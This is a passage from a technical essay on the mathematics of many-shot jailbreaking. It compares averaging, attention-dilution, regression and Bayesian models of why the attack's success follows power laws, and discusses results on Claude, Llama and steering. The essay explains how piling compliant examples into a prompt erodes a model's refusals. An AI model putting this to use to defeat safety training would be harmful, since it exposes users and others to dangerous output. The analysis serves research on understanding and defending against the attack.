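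If C is 100, α is 0.5 and n_c is 4, the average rate is α/n_c, or 0.125 per shot.

| Shots | Average NLL over all prompts | NLL of a prompt with the average rate | Share of the average due to the slowest tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| 12 | 50 | 22 | 20% |
| 60 | 25 | 0.06 | 38% |
| 252 | 12.5 | about 2 × 10⁻¹² | 69% |

By 252 shots, a prompt whose resistance falls at the average rate has essentially none left, but the average resistance across all prompts is still an eighth of its starting value. The tenth of prompts whose resistance falls most slowly account for more than two-thirds of what remains.

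Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on many-shot jailbreaking, so it is only a possibility. In its favor, it produces the formula that Anil and colleagues preferred for some of their data, but other explanations might too.

The main weakness of the averaging account is its assumption that each prompt's NLL falls exponentially. This is plausible late in the curve if each shot adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of complying, because the remaining chance of a safe answer and the NLL then both shrink by about the same factor with every shot. Early on, while compliance is still very unlikely, the same process makes the NLL fall linearly, by a fixed amount per shot. The averaging account therefore fits the yes-or-no questions better than the long answers, where much of the NLL reflects wording rather than whether the model complies.

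Researchers could test this explanation by plotting a curve for each question, averaged over many selections of examples. If the explanation is right, these curves should bend downwards on log-log axes even where the overall average is straight, and the median should fall much faster than the mean. In the invented case, the median NLL at 252 shots is about 0.00006 and the mean is 12.5. If each question's curve were itself a power law, averaging over questions would not be needed to explain the overall power law.

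### The same effect in other kinds of learning

The best evidence that averaging matters for language models comes from repeated attempts at the same prompt. In data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 HarmBench prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the exponential curves for single prompts usually produced a power law when averaged.

They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of single-attempt success rates p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. This requires enough extremely hard prompts, in the right proportions. Llama 3 8B did not have them, because every prompt succeeded within the budget, and its average curve fell faster than any power law.

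The parallel with many-shot jailbreaking is incomplete. When attempts on a prompt are independent, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k, which must fall exponentially. Shots within one prompt are not independent attempts, so each prompt's NLL need not fall exponentially.

A power law found this way may also fail to hold over a wider range. *Escaping Alignment* measured the exponent over short stretches of the curve for repeated attempts. The exponent rose from 0.1 at 2 attempts to above 2 at 100 to 1,000 attempts, without levelling off. The same check on many-shot curves would show whether they have a stable exponent or only look straight over the range tested.

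Psychologists have had a similar dispute about practice. In 1981, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed that the time people take to do a task falls as a power of the number of trials. They wrote that a log-log plot always yields "a straight line, more or less", as quoted in *Seer* (2026), a work on fitting learning curves. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort challenged this in *The Power Law Repealed* (2000). They fitted a power law and an exponential to 40 sets of data, and the exponential did better in all the sets that had not been averaged over learners or conditions. Averaging had biased the earlier results towards a power law.

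The *EdgeBench* results show that an average can look smooth even when its parts are irregular. Individual tasks had long plateaus, sudden jumps and some reversals, yet for each of the five AI models, the average over 134 tasks followed an S-shaped curve almost perfectly. The fit improved steadily as the average included more tasks.

Power laws can also arise from variety within what a single learner encounters. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, models learning as a growing collection of mastered situations. In the simplest case the learner masters a situation the first time it comes up and never forgets it. If situation k comes up with probability pₖ, the chance that the next situation is still unfamiliar after t trials is

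Σ pₖ·(1 − pₖ)^t

When all situations are equally common, the unfamiliar share falls exponentially. When their frequencies follow a Zipf-type distribution, with a few common situations and many rare ones, it falls as a power law. For example, if the k-th most common situation has a frequency proportional to 1/k², the unfamiliar share falls roughly as t^(−1/2). The decline is slow because the rare situations take much longer to become familiar than the common ones.

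If this model described many-shot jailbreaking, each shot would cover one kind of request, and the curve would reflect how often the different kinds occur. The simple version cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not allow for generalisation from one situation to another, and Claude 2.0 did generalise to a category of request absent from the examples, provided the examples were varied. But Novikov's broader conclusion still applies: quite different mechanisms can produce learning curves with the same shape, so the shape alone is not enough to determine how the learner works.

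### From the same curve to the same mechanism

Harmful and harmless tasks both follow a power law, which Anil and colleagues count as some evidence that they rely on similar mechanisms. However, averaging over prompts, a long tail of rare situations, and attention over many examples can all produce a power law. The shared shape would therefore not be very surprising even if the mechanisms were different, which limits how much evidence it provides.

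The same formula can describe processes that work very differently. A language model's prediction error during pretraining also falls roughly as a power law in the amount of data, but pretraining changes the model's weights and in-context learning does not. In *EdgeBench*, the S-shaped curve that describes the agents' improvement on a task also describes how benchmark scores rise as developers scale up pretraining.

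If the same mechanism were at work in harmless and harmful tasks, we might expect the more detailed formulas to fit both. One of these, the joint law, fits TruthfulQA and school mathematics but apparently not the psychopathy questions. This is slight evidence against a shared mechanism, although the difference between yes-or-no answers and longer ones could also explain it.

Changing the model is a more direct test, because anything that disables a shared mechanism should affect both kinds of learning. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to resist many-shot jailbreaks, which flattened the NLL curves for harmful answers and in some cases removed their downward slope. The model still did about as well as before on a number task that it could learn only from examples in the prompt. So the two kinds of learning are at least partly separable. They could still share the mechanism that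 extracts a pattern from examples, if the fine-tuning changed only whether the model acts on a harmful pattern it has found.

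## Models in which attention copies or averages the examples

Many processes produce similar curves, so a good theory of many-shot jailbreaking has to predict something more specific than a smooth decline, such as the exponent. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues work through two simple ways an attention head might handle the examples, and both give an exponent of 1.

### Averaging the examples

The toy model has three stages. In the early layers, the network gathers the content of each of the n examples onto that example's last token. In a middle layer, one attention head attends equally to these n tokens and writes their average onto a token in the final question. The remaining layers combine the average with the question to produce an answer. The examples can influence the answer only through this average.

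Anil and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "banana→yellow, grass→green, blood→red, sky→". The token "yellow" collects a summary of the first pair, "green" of the second, and "red" of the third. The head then writes the average of the three summaries onto the last arrow. This example simplifies the task-vector findings, which came from prompts with about ten shots.

Let vᵢ be the vector that the head would output if it attended only to shot i. With n shots, its output is

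hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

If the shots are a random sample from a large pool, each vᵢ is a common mean v plus a random deviation, and the deviations partly cancel when averaged. By the central limit theorem, hₙ − v is approximately normal for large n, and its typical size is proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of shots halves it.

This might suggest an exponent of 1/2, but the measured curves average over many prompts. Let f(h) be the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed question when the head outputs h. If h is a single number, a Taylor expansion around v gives

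f(hₙ) ≈ f(v) + f′(v)·(hₙ − v) + ½·f″(v)·(hₙ − v)²

Now average over random selections of shots. The middle term vanishes, because the deviations average to zero. The last term remains, because squares cannot cancel. The average of (hₙ − v)² is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance between shots, so

E[f(hₙ)] ≈ f(v) + f″(v)·σ² / (2n)

The gap between the average success rate and its limit therefore shrinks as 1/n. For vectors, f″(v)·σ² is replaced by the trace of the product of the second-derivative matrix and the covariance matrix. The published expansion omits the factor of ½, but this omission does not affect the exponent.

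An invented example shows how a single prompt differs from the average over prompts. Suppose each shot contributes +1 or −1 with equal probability, so v is zero, and let f(h) = 0.8 + 0.1h − 0.3h². With 100 shots, h is typically about 0.1 or −0.1, which gives a success probability of 0.807 or 0.787. A single prompt is therefore about 0.01 away from the limit of 0.8, while the average over prompts is 0.797, which is 0.003 away. With 400 shots, the typical gap for a single prompt is about half as large, and the gap for the average is a quarter as large.

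The April 2024 version of Anil and colleagues' paper gave an exponent of 1 only for exact repetition, such as a prompt that repeats the letter "a". For varied examples it gave 1/2, because it bounded the gap for a single prompt instead of averaging over prompts. The later figure of 1 is the right one to compare with the published curves.

If the limiting probability is above zero, the NLL also approaches its floor as 1/n, because a small change in the probability produces a proportional change in its logarithm.

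The toy model explains how quickly the success rate converges, but it does not guarantee that more shots help the attack. The success rate rises towards its limit only if f″(v) is negative, as it is in the example above. If f″(v) were positive, the average success rate would fall as the attacker added shots.

### Attention to the start of the prompt

The other derivation works even if the shots don't vary. Some of the head's attention goes to the start-of-sequence token, which marks the beginning of the prompt, and this share shrinks as the number of shots grows.

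Suppose the head gives the start token c times as much weight as one shot. Its share of the attention is then c/(n + c), and the shots together receive n/(n + c). Let v₀ be the head's output if it attended only to the start token, and let every shot contribute the same v. The output is

hₙ = c/(n + c)·v₀ + n/(n + c)·v = v + c/(n + c)·(v₀ − v)

The head computes each token's weight by exponentiating its raw score, so a modest difference in scores can make c large. A start token that scores 3 points higher than a shot gets about 20 times the shot's weight. With c at 20, the shares are as follows.

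| Shots | Start token's share | Slope of the share on log-log axes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | −0.05 |
| 5 | 80% | −0.20 |
| 20 | 50% | −0.50 |
| 80 | 20% | −0.80 |
| 200 | 9% | −0.91 |

Close to the limit, the gap in the success probability is proportional to this share. The first-order term does not vanish, because the start token pulls the output in the same direction in every prompt. The share equals (1 + n/c)^(−1), a bounded power law with an exponent of 1 and n_c = c, so n_c is the number of shots whose combined weight matches that of the start token.

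Dilution also explains more naturally why short attacks fail. With dilution, the head's output starts at v₀ when there are no examples and moves gradually towards v as shots are added. If the head only averaged the shots, its output after one shot would already be v plus noise, and further shots would only reduce the noise. Attacks with few shots would then have to fail entirely because of that noise.

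### Testing the predictions

The measured exponents vary with the task and, on many tests, with the size of the model, which is some evidence against a single universal exponent. Differences in n_c could also explain some of this variation, because the slope of a bounded power law depends on n_c as well as on the exponent. With c at 20, the average slope between 8 and 128 shots is −0.60, and a different c would give a different slope.

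Slopes steeper than 1 are harder to reconcile with the formula. When the number of shots grows a hundredfold, a power law with an exponent of 1 lowers the NLL by at most a factor of 100, and by less if there is a floor or the curve starts out flat. On the personality questions, the plotted NLL falls by several powers of ten over roughly the same increase in shots.

The derivations could still be right about the mechanism, because they only describe the approach to a limit. Both use a Taylor expansion that holds when hₙ is close to v, but most of the published measurements cover the earlier stretch, where the model changes from refusing to complying. In the following invented example, attention to the start token shrinks as before, with c = 20, and the log-odds of a harmful answer depend linearly on the head's output. The log-odds are −3 when the head attends only to the start token and +9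 when it attends only to the shots.

| Shots | Log-odds of a harmful answer | NLL | Slope from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.6 | 1.04 | |
| 20 | 3.0 | 0.049 | −2.2 |
| 80 | 6.6 | 0.0014 | −2.6 |
| 320 | 8.3 | 0.00025 | −1.2 |
| 1,280 | 8.8 | 0.00015 | −0.4 |

From 5 to 80 shots, the points lie close to a straight line with an exponent of about 2.4. The NLL then levels off towards a floor of 0.00012, and only the small gap above that floor shrinks roughly as 1/n. So dilution can produce a steep, nearly straight curve over the range researchers have measured. But the exponent of 2.4 depends on the chosen log-odds and on c, so the mechanism no longer predicts any particular exponent. To test the mechanism, someone would have to measure the attention weights and the head's effect on the answer, then check whether they reproduce the curve. Anil and colleagues left testing both mechanisms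 to later work.

The toy model also makes two doubtful assumptions, that a head gives each shot's summary equal weight and that each summary is made separately. If both were true, the order of the shots would not matter. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) found that the output probabilities of Meta's language model LLaMA-7B changed noticeably when the same eight examples were put in ten different orders. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) found that later examples draw on earlier ones in Google's Gemma-2 model, so the summaries are not always separate. Weak dependence between shots would probably leave the 1/n rate intact, because their deviations would still mostly cancel, but strong dependence might not.

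### Copying words and copying tasks

Anil and colleagues treat an induction head that continues "a a a a" as a special case of their model. This head copies literally, raising the probability of a token already in the prompt. In a many-shot attack, literal copying could supply a typical opening phrase or a familiar layout, which could explain part of the fall in the NLL. It could not supply the content of an answer on a topic the examples never mention, yet Claude 2.0 gave such answers when the examples were varied. Literal copying would also fail on yes-or-no questions if the harmful answer were "yes" to some and "no" to others.

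Harmless prompts show the same limitation. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that pairs the moves of five chess openings with landmarks, such as the London System with Big Ben and the French Defence with the Eiffel Tower. Given the moves of the Italian Game, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered "Colosseum", a word that appeared in none of the examples. The model had to recognise the opening, connect its name to a country and recall a landmark there.

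A more abstract kind of copying would transfer the task instead of the words. Anil and colleagues suggest how this could work in their April 2024 appendix. They split each shot's contribution into a part that all the shots share, such as "identify the color", and a part specific to that shot, such as "say red". Averaging over more shots preserves the shared part, while "say red", "say green" and "say yellow" increasingly cancel out.

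For a jailbreak, the shared part would be something like "answer the request", and the specific parts would be the topics and facts of the individual answers. The network would have to represent compliance similarly across very different topics. Its later layers would then have to apply that instruction to the new question for every token of a long answer, using knowledge stored in the weights. On this view, the examples change whether the model uses its stored knowledge of the forbidden topic, without adding to that knowledge.

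This could also explain why examples about discrimination alone failed to elicit deceptive answers. If every example concerns discrimination, the topic is part of what they share and does not cancel, so the average amounts to "answer requests about discrimination". But the evidence for this is mixed, since Kim and colleagues did not find that varied examples were consistently better. The exponent doesn't distinguish literal from abstract copying, because the toy model gives an exponent of 1 for both.

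### Weighting examples by similarity

Equal attention to every shot is a strong assumption, and relaxing it changes the exponent. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, study transformers that see pairs of inputs xᵢ and numerical answers yᵢ and must predict the answer for a new input x. They prove that a transformer can compute exactly this weighted average:

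prediction = Σ wᵢ·yᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / h²)

Examples close to the new input get the most weight, and the bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. (Here h is a distance, not the head's output.) In transformers trained on such tasks, the attention scores closely matched this bell-shaped weighting.

The exponent comes from the choice of h. Suppose the inputs vary in d independent ways. About n·h^d examples then lie within a distance h of the new input, and averaging over them leaves a squared error of about 1/(n·h^d) from chance variation. A larger h brings in more examples, but their answers may differ from the correct one by up to about h^s, where s measures how smoothly the answer changes with the input. This adds a squared error of about h^(2s). The total is smallest when the two errors are about equal, which happens when h is proportional to n^(−1/(2s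 + d)). The squared error is then proportional to

n^(−2s/(2s + d))

When s is 1, the answer changes at most in proportion to the distance between inputs. The exponents in that case are:

| Independent ways the inputs vary (d) | Exponent | Increase in examples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.17 | 64 times |
| 20 | 0.09 | 2,048 times |

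Shen, Hsu and colleagues prove this rate up to a logarithmic factor, provided the transformer has trained on enough tasks. Ching and colleagues remove the logarithmic factor and extend the result to smoother functions. They also show that a much smaller transformer is enough, with a parameter count that grows only as the logarithm of n. No method can guarantee a faster rate for every function of the given smoothness.

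These results make it less surprising that exponents differ between tasks. Harmful requests can vary in many ways, so a small exponent would be natural. But 2s/(2s + d) is always below 1, so the formula cannot explain the steep curves on the personality questions. It also doesn't include model size. A larger model might represent the same questions in fewer dimensions, which would raise its exponent, but this is an extra assumption. Nobody seems to have estimated s or d for compliance with harmful requests, and both theories are about squared error in predicting numbers, not the NLL of text.

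### Attention as gradient descent

Other work describes in-context learning as a form of training that happens while the model reads the prompt. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* how to choose the weights of one simplified attention layer so that its output matches one step of gradient descent on the examples. When they trained small attention-only models on linear regression, the models arrived at nearly the same solution.

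This is closely related to averaging. For a linear model that starts with all its weights at zero, *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives the weights after one step as η·Σ yᵢxᵢ, where η is the step size. The prediction for a new input x is therefore

η·Σ yᵢ·(xᵢ·x)

This is a sum of the example answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new input. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) similarly relates standard attention to a gradient step whose size adapts to the examples.

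Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give a more general result. A transformer block consists of an attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network. They prove that adding context to the prompt has the same effect on the block's output as leaving the context out and changing the feed-forward network's first weight matrix W by

ΔW = (W·δA)·A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Here A(x) is the attention layer's output for the query alone, and δA is the change that the context makes to that output. ΔW changes step by step as the model reads more tokens, and Dherin and colleagues rewrite these steps as gradient descent. They acknowledge that this form follows algebraically from adding up the changes, since any sequence of additive updates can be written this way.

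The result holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of a network that is untrained or learns nothing from its examples, so it cannot predict an exponent. In experiments on linear regression, the implicit updates reduced the error in much the same way as fine-tuning on the same examples, which is some evidence of real learning. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory but leaves models trained on language to future work.

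More specific versions predict learning curves, but the curves differ. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) gives an error bound that falls as 1/M, where M is the number of examples in the test prompt, up to a remainder set by the length of the training prompts. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reports that error falls much faster for full transformers on noiseless linear problems with 20 unknowns. The error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, a slope of about −5 on a log-log plot.

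Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, show that the same task can give different curves depending on the number of attention layers. They analyse linear regression with P examples and D unknowns, using a network whose L attention layers perform L steps of gradient descent. If the inputs vary equally in all directions and there is no noise, their formula for one layer gives a loss of 1/(1 + P/D). This is another bounded power law with an exponent of 1, although the paper's text prints an exponent of −2. With infinitely many layers, the loss is 1 − P/D until it reaches zero at P = D, which is not a power law.

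The exponent is different when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the variance along the k-th direction is proportional to k^(−ν), and the part of the answer that depends on directions beyond the k-th is proportional to k^(−νβ). Roughly speaking, P examples are enough to learn the first P directions, so the remaining error is proportional to P^(−νβ). The power law in the number of examples thus comes from a power law in the data.

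The network's width and depth add separate terms to this loss. A larger network has a lower loss floor but the same exponent, as in Anil and colleagues' joint law, so this theory conflicts with the Claude 2.0 results in the same way.

It is also unclear whether real language models perform gradient descent on their examples. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their simplified models to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi object that full-batch gradient descent gives the same result whatever the order of the examples. They add that the published construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in some attention matrices to be zero, and LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse. They consider the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis.

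### Exponents from the statistics of text

If the exponent comes from the data, a language model's exponent might come from text itself. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that the error in predicting a token falls as a power of the token's position in the context. It suggested that the cause could be power-law correlations in language or a general feature of the architecture and its training.

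*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) develops the explanation based on language. Given the previous n tokens, the uncertainty about the next token falls toward a limit, and the gap to that limit shrinks as n^(−γ). The theory uses γ to predict how a model's loss falls with more training data. It does not explain why the power law in context length exists, because it treats the law as a measured property of text and estimates γ from the losses of trained models.

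This γ describes tokens rather than shots. Novikov points out that calling a learning curve a power law means little without saying what it is a function of. If all shots are about the same length, the number of tokens is proportional to the number of shots, so the same exponent applies to both. The larger problem is that the question-answer pairs in a many-shot prompt are in random order, so they share a task and a style but have none of the long-range structure of a book. Correlations in natural text therefore cannot produce the curve directly, although training on such text may affect how quickly a model comes to rely on a repeated pattern.

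Power laws also appear when the prompt contains only numbers. *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (2024) gave LLaMA-13b sequences from physical and mathematical systems, such as the path of a randomly moving particle, and measured how well it predicted the next value. The error fell approximately as a power of the sequence length, with an exponent fitted separately for each system. This result is more consistent with an exponent that depends on the task than with one set by attention or by language in general.

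All of these theories either assume their constants or fit them to curves. A stronger test for jailbreaking would be to estimate a quantity such as d or νβ from the model's internal activations on harmful requests, and use it to predict the exponent before measuring the curve.

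## Models in which each example is evidence about how to behave

The Bayesian account starts from what the examples reveal about the assistant, rather than from the network's computations, as attention models do. Training text contains both careful refusals and reckless answers, so a good prediction of the next reply depends on which kind of assistant is replying. A prompt full of compliant replies is evidence that the assistant is the reckless kind.

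### Two modes

Suppose every reply comes from one of two modes, a safe one that refuses harmful requests and a harmful one that complies. Before any examples, the harmful mode has a small prior probability λ. By Bayes' rule, each shot multiplies the odds of the harmful mode by a likelihood ratio, the probability of that shot under the harmful mode divided by its probability under the safe mode. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

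log-odds after n shots = log(λ/(1 − λ)) + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

Here eᵢ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for shot i. With natural logarithms, eᵢ is measured in nats, and a shot with eᵢ = 0.1 raises the odds by about 10.5%. If the shots are equally informative and independent of each other within each mode, every eᵢ is the same and the log-odds rise linearly with the number of shots.

To turn this into an NLL, suppose also that the harmful mode always gives the harmful answer and the safe mode never does. The probability of the harmful answer is then the probability of the harmful mode, so

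NLL(n) = log(1 + exp(−log-odds))

With a prior of one in a million, the log-odds start at −13.8. If each shot adds 0.1 nat, the odds are even after about 138 shots.

| Shots | Log-odds of the harmful mode | NLL | Slope from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −13.0 | 13.0 | |
| 16 | −12.2 | 12.2 | −0.09 |
| 32 | −10.6 | 10.6 | −0.20 |
| 64 | −7.4 | 7.4 | −0.52 |
| 128 | −1.0 | 1.3 | −2.5 |
| 256 | 11.8 | 0.0000076 | −17.4 |

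Well before the crossover, the NLL almost equals minus the log-odds, so it falls linearly, by 0.1 per shot. Well after it, the NLL almost equals the remaining chance of the safe mode, which decays exponentially, by 9.5% per shot. On log-log axes the curve is nearly flat at first and then falls steeply, whereas a power law would have the same slope in every row. Changing the prior would move the crossover, and changing the evidence per shot would rescale the horizontal axis, but neither would make the curve straight.

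The Bayesian account naturally explains why a few shots fail and a few hundred succeed. Its main difficulty is that, in its simplest form, it predicts the wrong curve for the personality questions, where the measured NLL becomes a straight line on log-log axes and stays straight to the end of the tested range.

### The law of Arora and colleagues

Arora and colleagues start from a more general case, with any finite number of possible tasks. Task m has a prior ρₘ and gives the example shown in the prompt a probability pₘ. Their proof assumes that the prompt contains n identical copies of this example. Task m gives the whole prompt a probability of pₘⁿ, so its posterior weight is proportional to ρₘ·pₘⁿ. The probability of seeing the example again is the average of the pₘ under these weights:

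P(next) = Σ ρₘ·pₘ^(n+1) / Σ ρₘ·pₘ^n

Real examples differ in length and informativeness, so Arora and colleagues multiply n by a fitted efficiency coefficient. They call it K, but since K is already the floor of the power law, it is κ here. With one harmful and one safe mode, the law becomes

P(next) = (ρ₊·P₊^(κn+1) + ρ₋·P₋^(κn+1)) / (ρ₊·P₊^(κn) + ρ₋·P₋^(κn))

P₊ and P₋ are the per-example probabilities of the harmful answer under the harmful and safe modes, and ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior probabilities of those modes. Each example adds κ·log(P₊/P₋) to the log-odds of the harmful mode, where κ scales the weight given to each example. As the number of examples n grows, the probability of the harmful answer approaches P₊, so its negative log-likelihood (NLL) has a floor of −log P₊.

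The number of shots needed depends heavily on the coefficient κ. Suppose the harmful answer to a yes-or-no question has a probability of 99% under the harmful mode and 1% under the safe mode. With κ at 1, as strict Bayesian updating requires, each shot adds 4.6 nats of evidence for the harmful mode, and a prior of one in a million reaches even odds after about three shots. To reach even odds at 138 shots instead, κ would have to be about 0.022, so that 46 shots counted as much as one does under strict updating. The theory doesn't predict this value. Statisticians call a posterior with this kind of multiplier a fractional posterior.

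On synthetic data, at least, the fitted constants are plausible. Arora and colleagues sampled their training text equally from five random processes, and the priors they recovered from the learning curves were noisy but roughly equal. The efficiency coefficient generally rose with the length of the examples, as expected if longer examples carry more information. These checks are more informative than the quality of the fit, since the other formulas fit about as well.

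For large n, the two-mode law gives

NLL − floor ≈ (ρ₋/ρ₊)·(1 − P₋/P₊)·(P₋/P₊)^(κn)

This is again an exponential. With more tasks, the curve is still exponential in the long run, because the rival task that fades most slowly comes to account for nearly all of the gap. But many rival tasks that fade at different rates could produce something close to a power law over a limited range, for the same mathematical reason that averaging over prompts can.

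### A theorem about long prompts

The two-mode picture also has a consequence for safety that does not depend on the exact curve. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that if a model is a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved component, some prompt can make it behave almost as badly as the bad component does alone. The number of sentences needed is at most

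(1/β)·(log(1/λ) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Here λ is the prior weight of the bad component, and ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to that component's, on a scale from −1 to +1. β is a lower limit on the average evidence per sentence when the prompt is drawn from the bad component. The theorem holds for any λ above zero. Because λ appears only inside a logarithm, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences.

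The theorem assumes that a model divides into a safe component and a bad one, and that the two stay distinguishable however long the prompt becomes. A model may not divide this way, and the theorem would not apply if training had removed the bad component entirely. Under the theorem, text that supports the safe component can also shift the model toward safe behavior. In an extension, Wolf and colleagues show that a fixed aligning prompt placed before the user's text increases the length of text the user needs to elicit bad behavior, roughly in proportion to the length of the aligning prompt.

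Wolf and colleagues tested whether a real model behaves like this, using the chat version of Llama 2 13B. No one knows how to extract a component from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave disagreeably and used it as a stand-in for the component. They gave both models increasingly long prompts written by the disagreeable copy and measured how much their predictions differed. Under the theory, the difference is at most log(1 + exp(log(1/λ) − β·|s|)) for a prompt of |s| sentences. This bound has the same form as the NLL in the two-mode example.

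The gap fell roughly linearly over the first three sentences, and the model's behaviour changed at about the length the fitted constants implied. Across two behaviours, log(1/λ) was between 18 and 30, and β was between 5 and 20 nats per sentence, far more than the 0.1 nat per shot in the invented example. The experiment supports the idea that the model switches between two kinds of behaviour, but the switch happened too quickly to show much about the shape of a curve that extends over hundreds of shots.

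### Modes that form a continuum

The exponential arises because the model chooses from a finite list of modes and the evidence against each wrong one accumulates at a steady rate. Bayes' rule itself does not require an exponential. If the possible modes form a continuum, some wrong ones are so close to the right one that ruling them out takes a very large number of examples.

The standard example is a coin of unknown bias. Suppose a learner knows only that the assistant complies at some fixed rate, and starts with a beta distribution over that rate, with constants a and b. After n compliant examples in a row, the expected chance that the next reply is a refusal is

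b/(a + b + n) = b/(a + b) · (1 + n/(a + b))^(−1)

This is a bounded power law with an exponent of 1 and n_c = a + b. If all compliance rates are equally likely at first, a and b are both 1, and the chance of a refusal after 98 compliant examples is still 1 in 100. The examples are strong evidence of a high compliance rate, but they provide little evidence to distinguish an assistant that always complies from one that complies 99.9% of the time.

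An exponent fixed at 1 would have the same trouble with steep curves as the attention models. But the exponent changes if the learner also gives some prior probability to the assistant always complying. Suppose this hypothesis gets half of the prior, and the other half is spread evenly over all rates. After n compliant examples, the posterior probability that the assistant always complies is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A refusal is possible only under the even spread, which has the remaining probability of 1/(n + 2) and itself predicts a refusal with probability 1/(n + 2). The overall chance of a refusal is therefore 1/(n + 2)², which gives an exponent of 2. With a general beta distribution in place of the even spread, the exponent is 1 + b.

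A Bayesian learner with independent examples can produce a power law, and its exponent can depend on the prior. This version seems untested on jailbreaking, where the published Bayesian models use two modes or a finite list. Applying it there would require explaining why the prior over compliance rates has the necessary form near 100%.

### Letting the evidence fade

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) keep the two modes but let later shots count for less. The total evidence after N shots is γ·N^(1−α). When α is zero, every shot adds the same amount, as in ordinary Bayesian updating. When α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of shots only doubles the evidence.

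They combined the examples with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations. To build the vector, they took the average activation at the last token of inputs showing a target behaviour and subtracted the average for inputs showing its opposite. They multiplied the vector by a magnitude m and added it at a single layer. A positive m pushes the model toward the behaviour and a negative m pushes it away.

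If the model represents the behaviour as a direction in its activations, and if its log-odds depend linearly on how far the activations lie along that direction, steering should add a fixed amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains. The full model is then

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, and a is the effect of one unit of steering. The constants a, b, γ and α all come from fitting the data.

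The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, one each on psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. In each set, "yes" matched the trait or belief for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model could not succeed by repeating one word. Bigelow and colleagues tried 25 prompt lengths from 0 to 128 shots and 33 steering magnitudes, with 100 random selections of examples for each combination.

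They fitted the four constants on some steering magnitudes and predicted the model's average probabilities at the others. The correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.98, averaged over the five sets. It was almost the same for similarly sized Qwen and Gemma models and for Llama-3.1-70B, although the 70B model adopted the traits after only a few examples. The correlation was 0.96 on a harmless task in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

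The model also predicts the number of shots at which the trait-matching answer becomes more likely than not. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

The correlation between the predicted and measured crossover points was 0.97 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 on Qwen and 0.97 on Gemma.

Suppose, for illustration, that b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the crossover is at 6², or 36 shots. Steering that subtracts 3 from the log-odds moves it to 9², or 81 shots, and steering that adds 3 moves it to 3², or 9 shots. The two shifts are the same size in log-odds but change the number of shots by different amounts, because each additional shot adds less evidence than the one before.

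This additivity is the most interesting result, because steering acts on the model's internals while the examples act through the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as changing the prior and examples as changing the likelihood. The data fit this interpretation, but they would fit equally well if the two influences were added before a final logistic step and nothing inside the model corresponded to a prior.

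The additive pattern did not hold at large steering magnitudes, where the model's answers drifted toward 50–50 even with many examples. On the smaller phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues add that their formula fits the average of many runs better than the raw behaviour. The formula could therefore describe average behaviour but not how the model processes any particular prompt.

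### Where the discount comes from

Bigelow and colleagues chose the discount to accommodate the power laws that Anil and colleagues and others had already observed, rather than deriving it from Bayes' rule. In their appendix, they assume that the NLL of the n-th example exceeds its floor by A/n^α. Summed over N examples, this excess is proportional to N^(1−α), and they scale the evidence to match. Because the model assumes that learning slows down as a power law, it cannot explain why it does.

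The formula also does not reproduce the power law that was put into it. Without steering, the NLL after the crossover is approximately exp(−b − γ·N^(1−α)), a stretched exponential. It falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential, but on log-log axes it still keeps bending downwards. The line would be straight only if the evidence grew as the logarithm of the number of shots, so that each new shot added an amount proportional to 1/N. If the log-odds are b + c·log N, the NLL after the crossover is approximately e^(−b)·N^(−c), a power law with exponent c.

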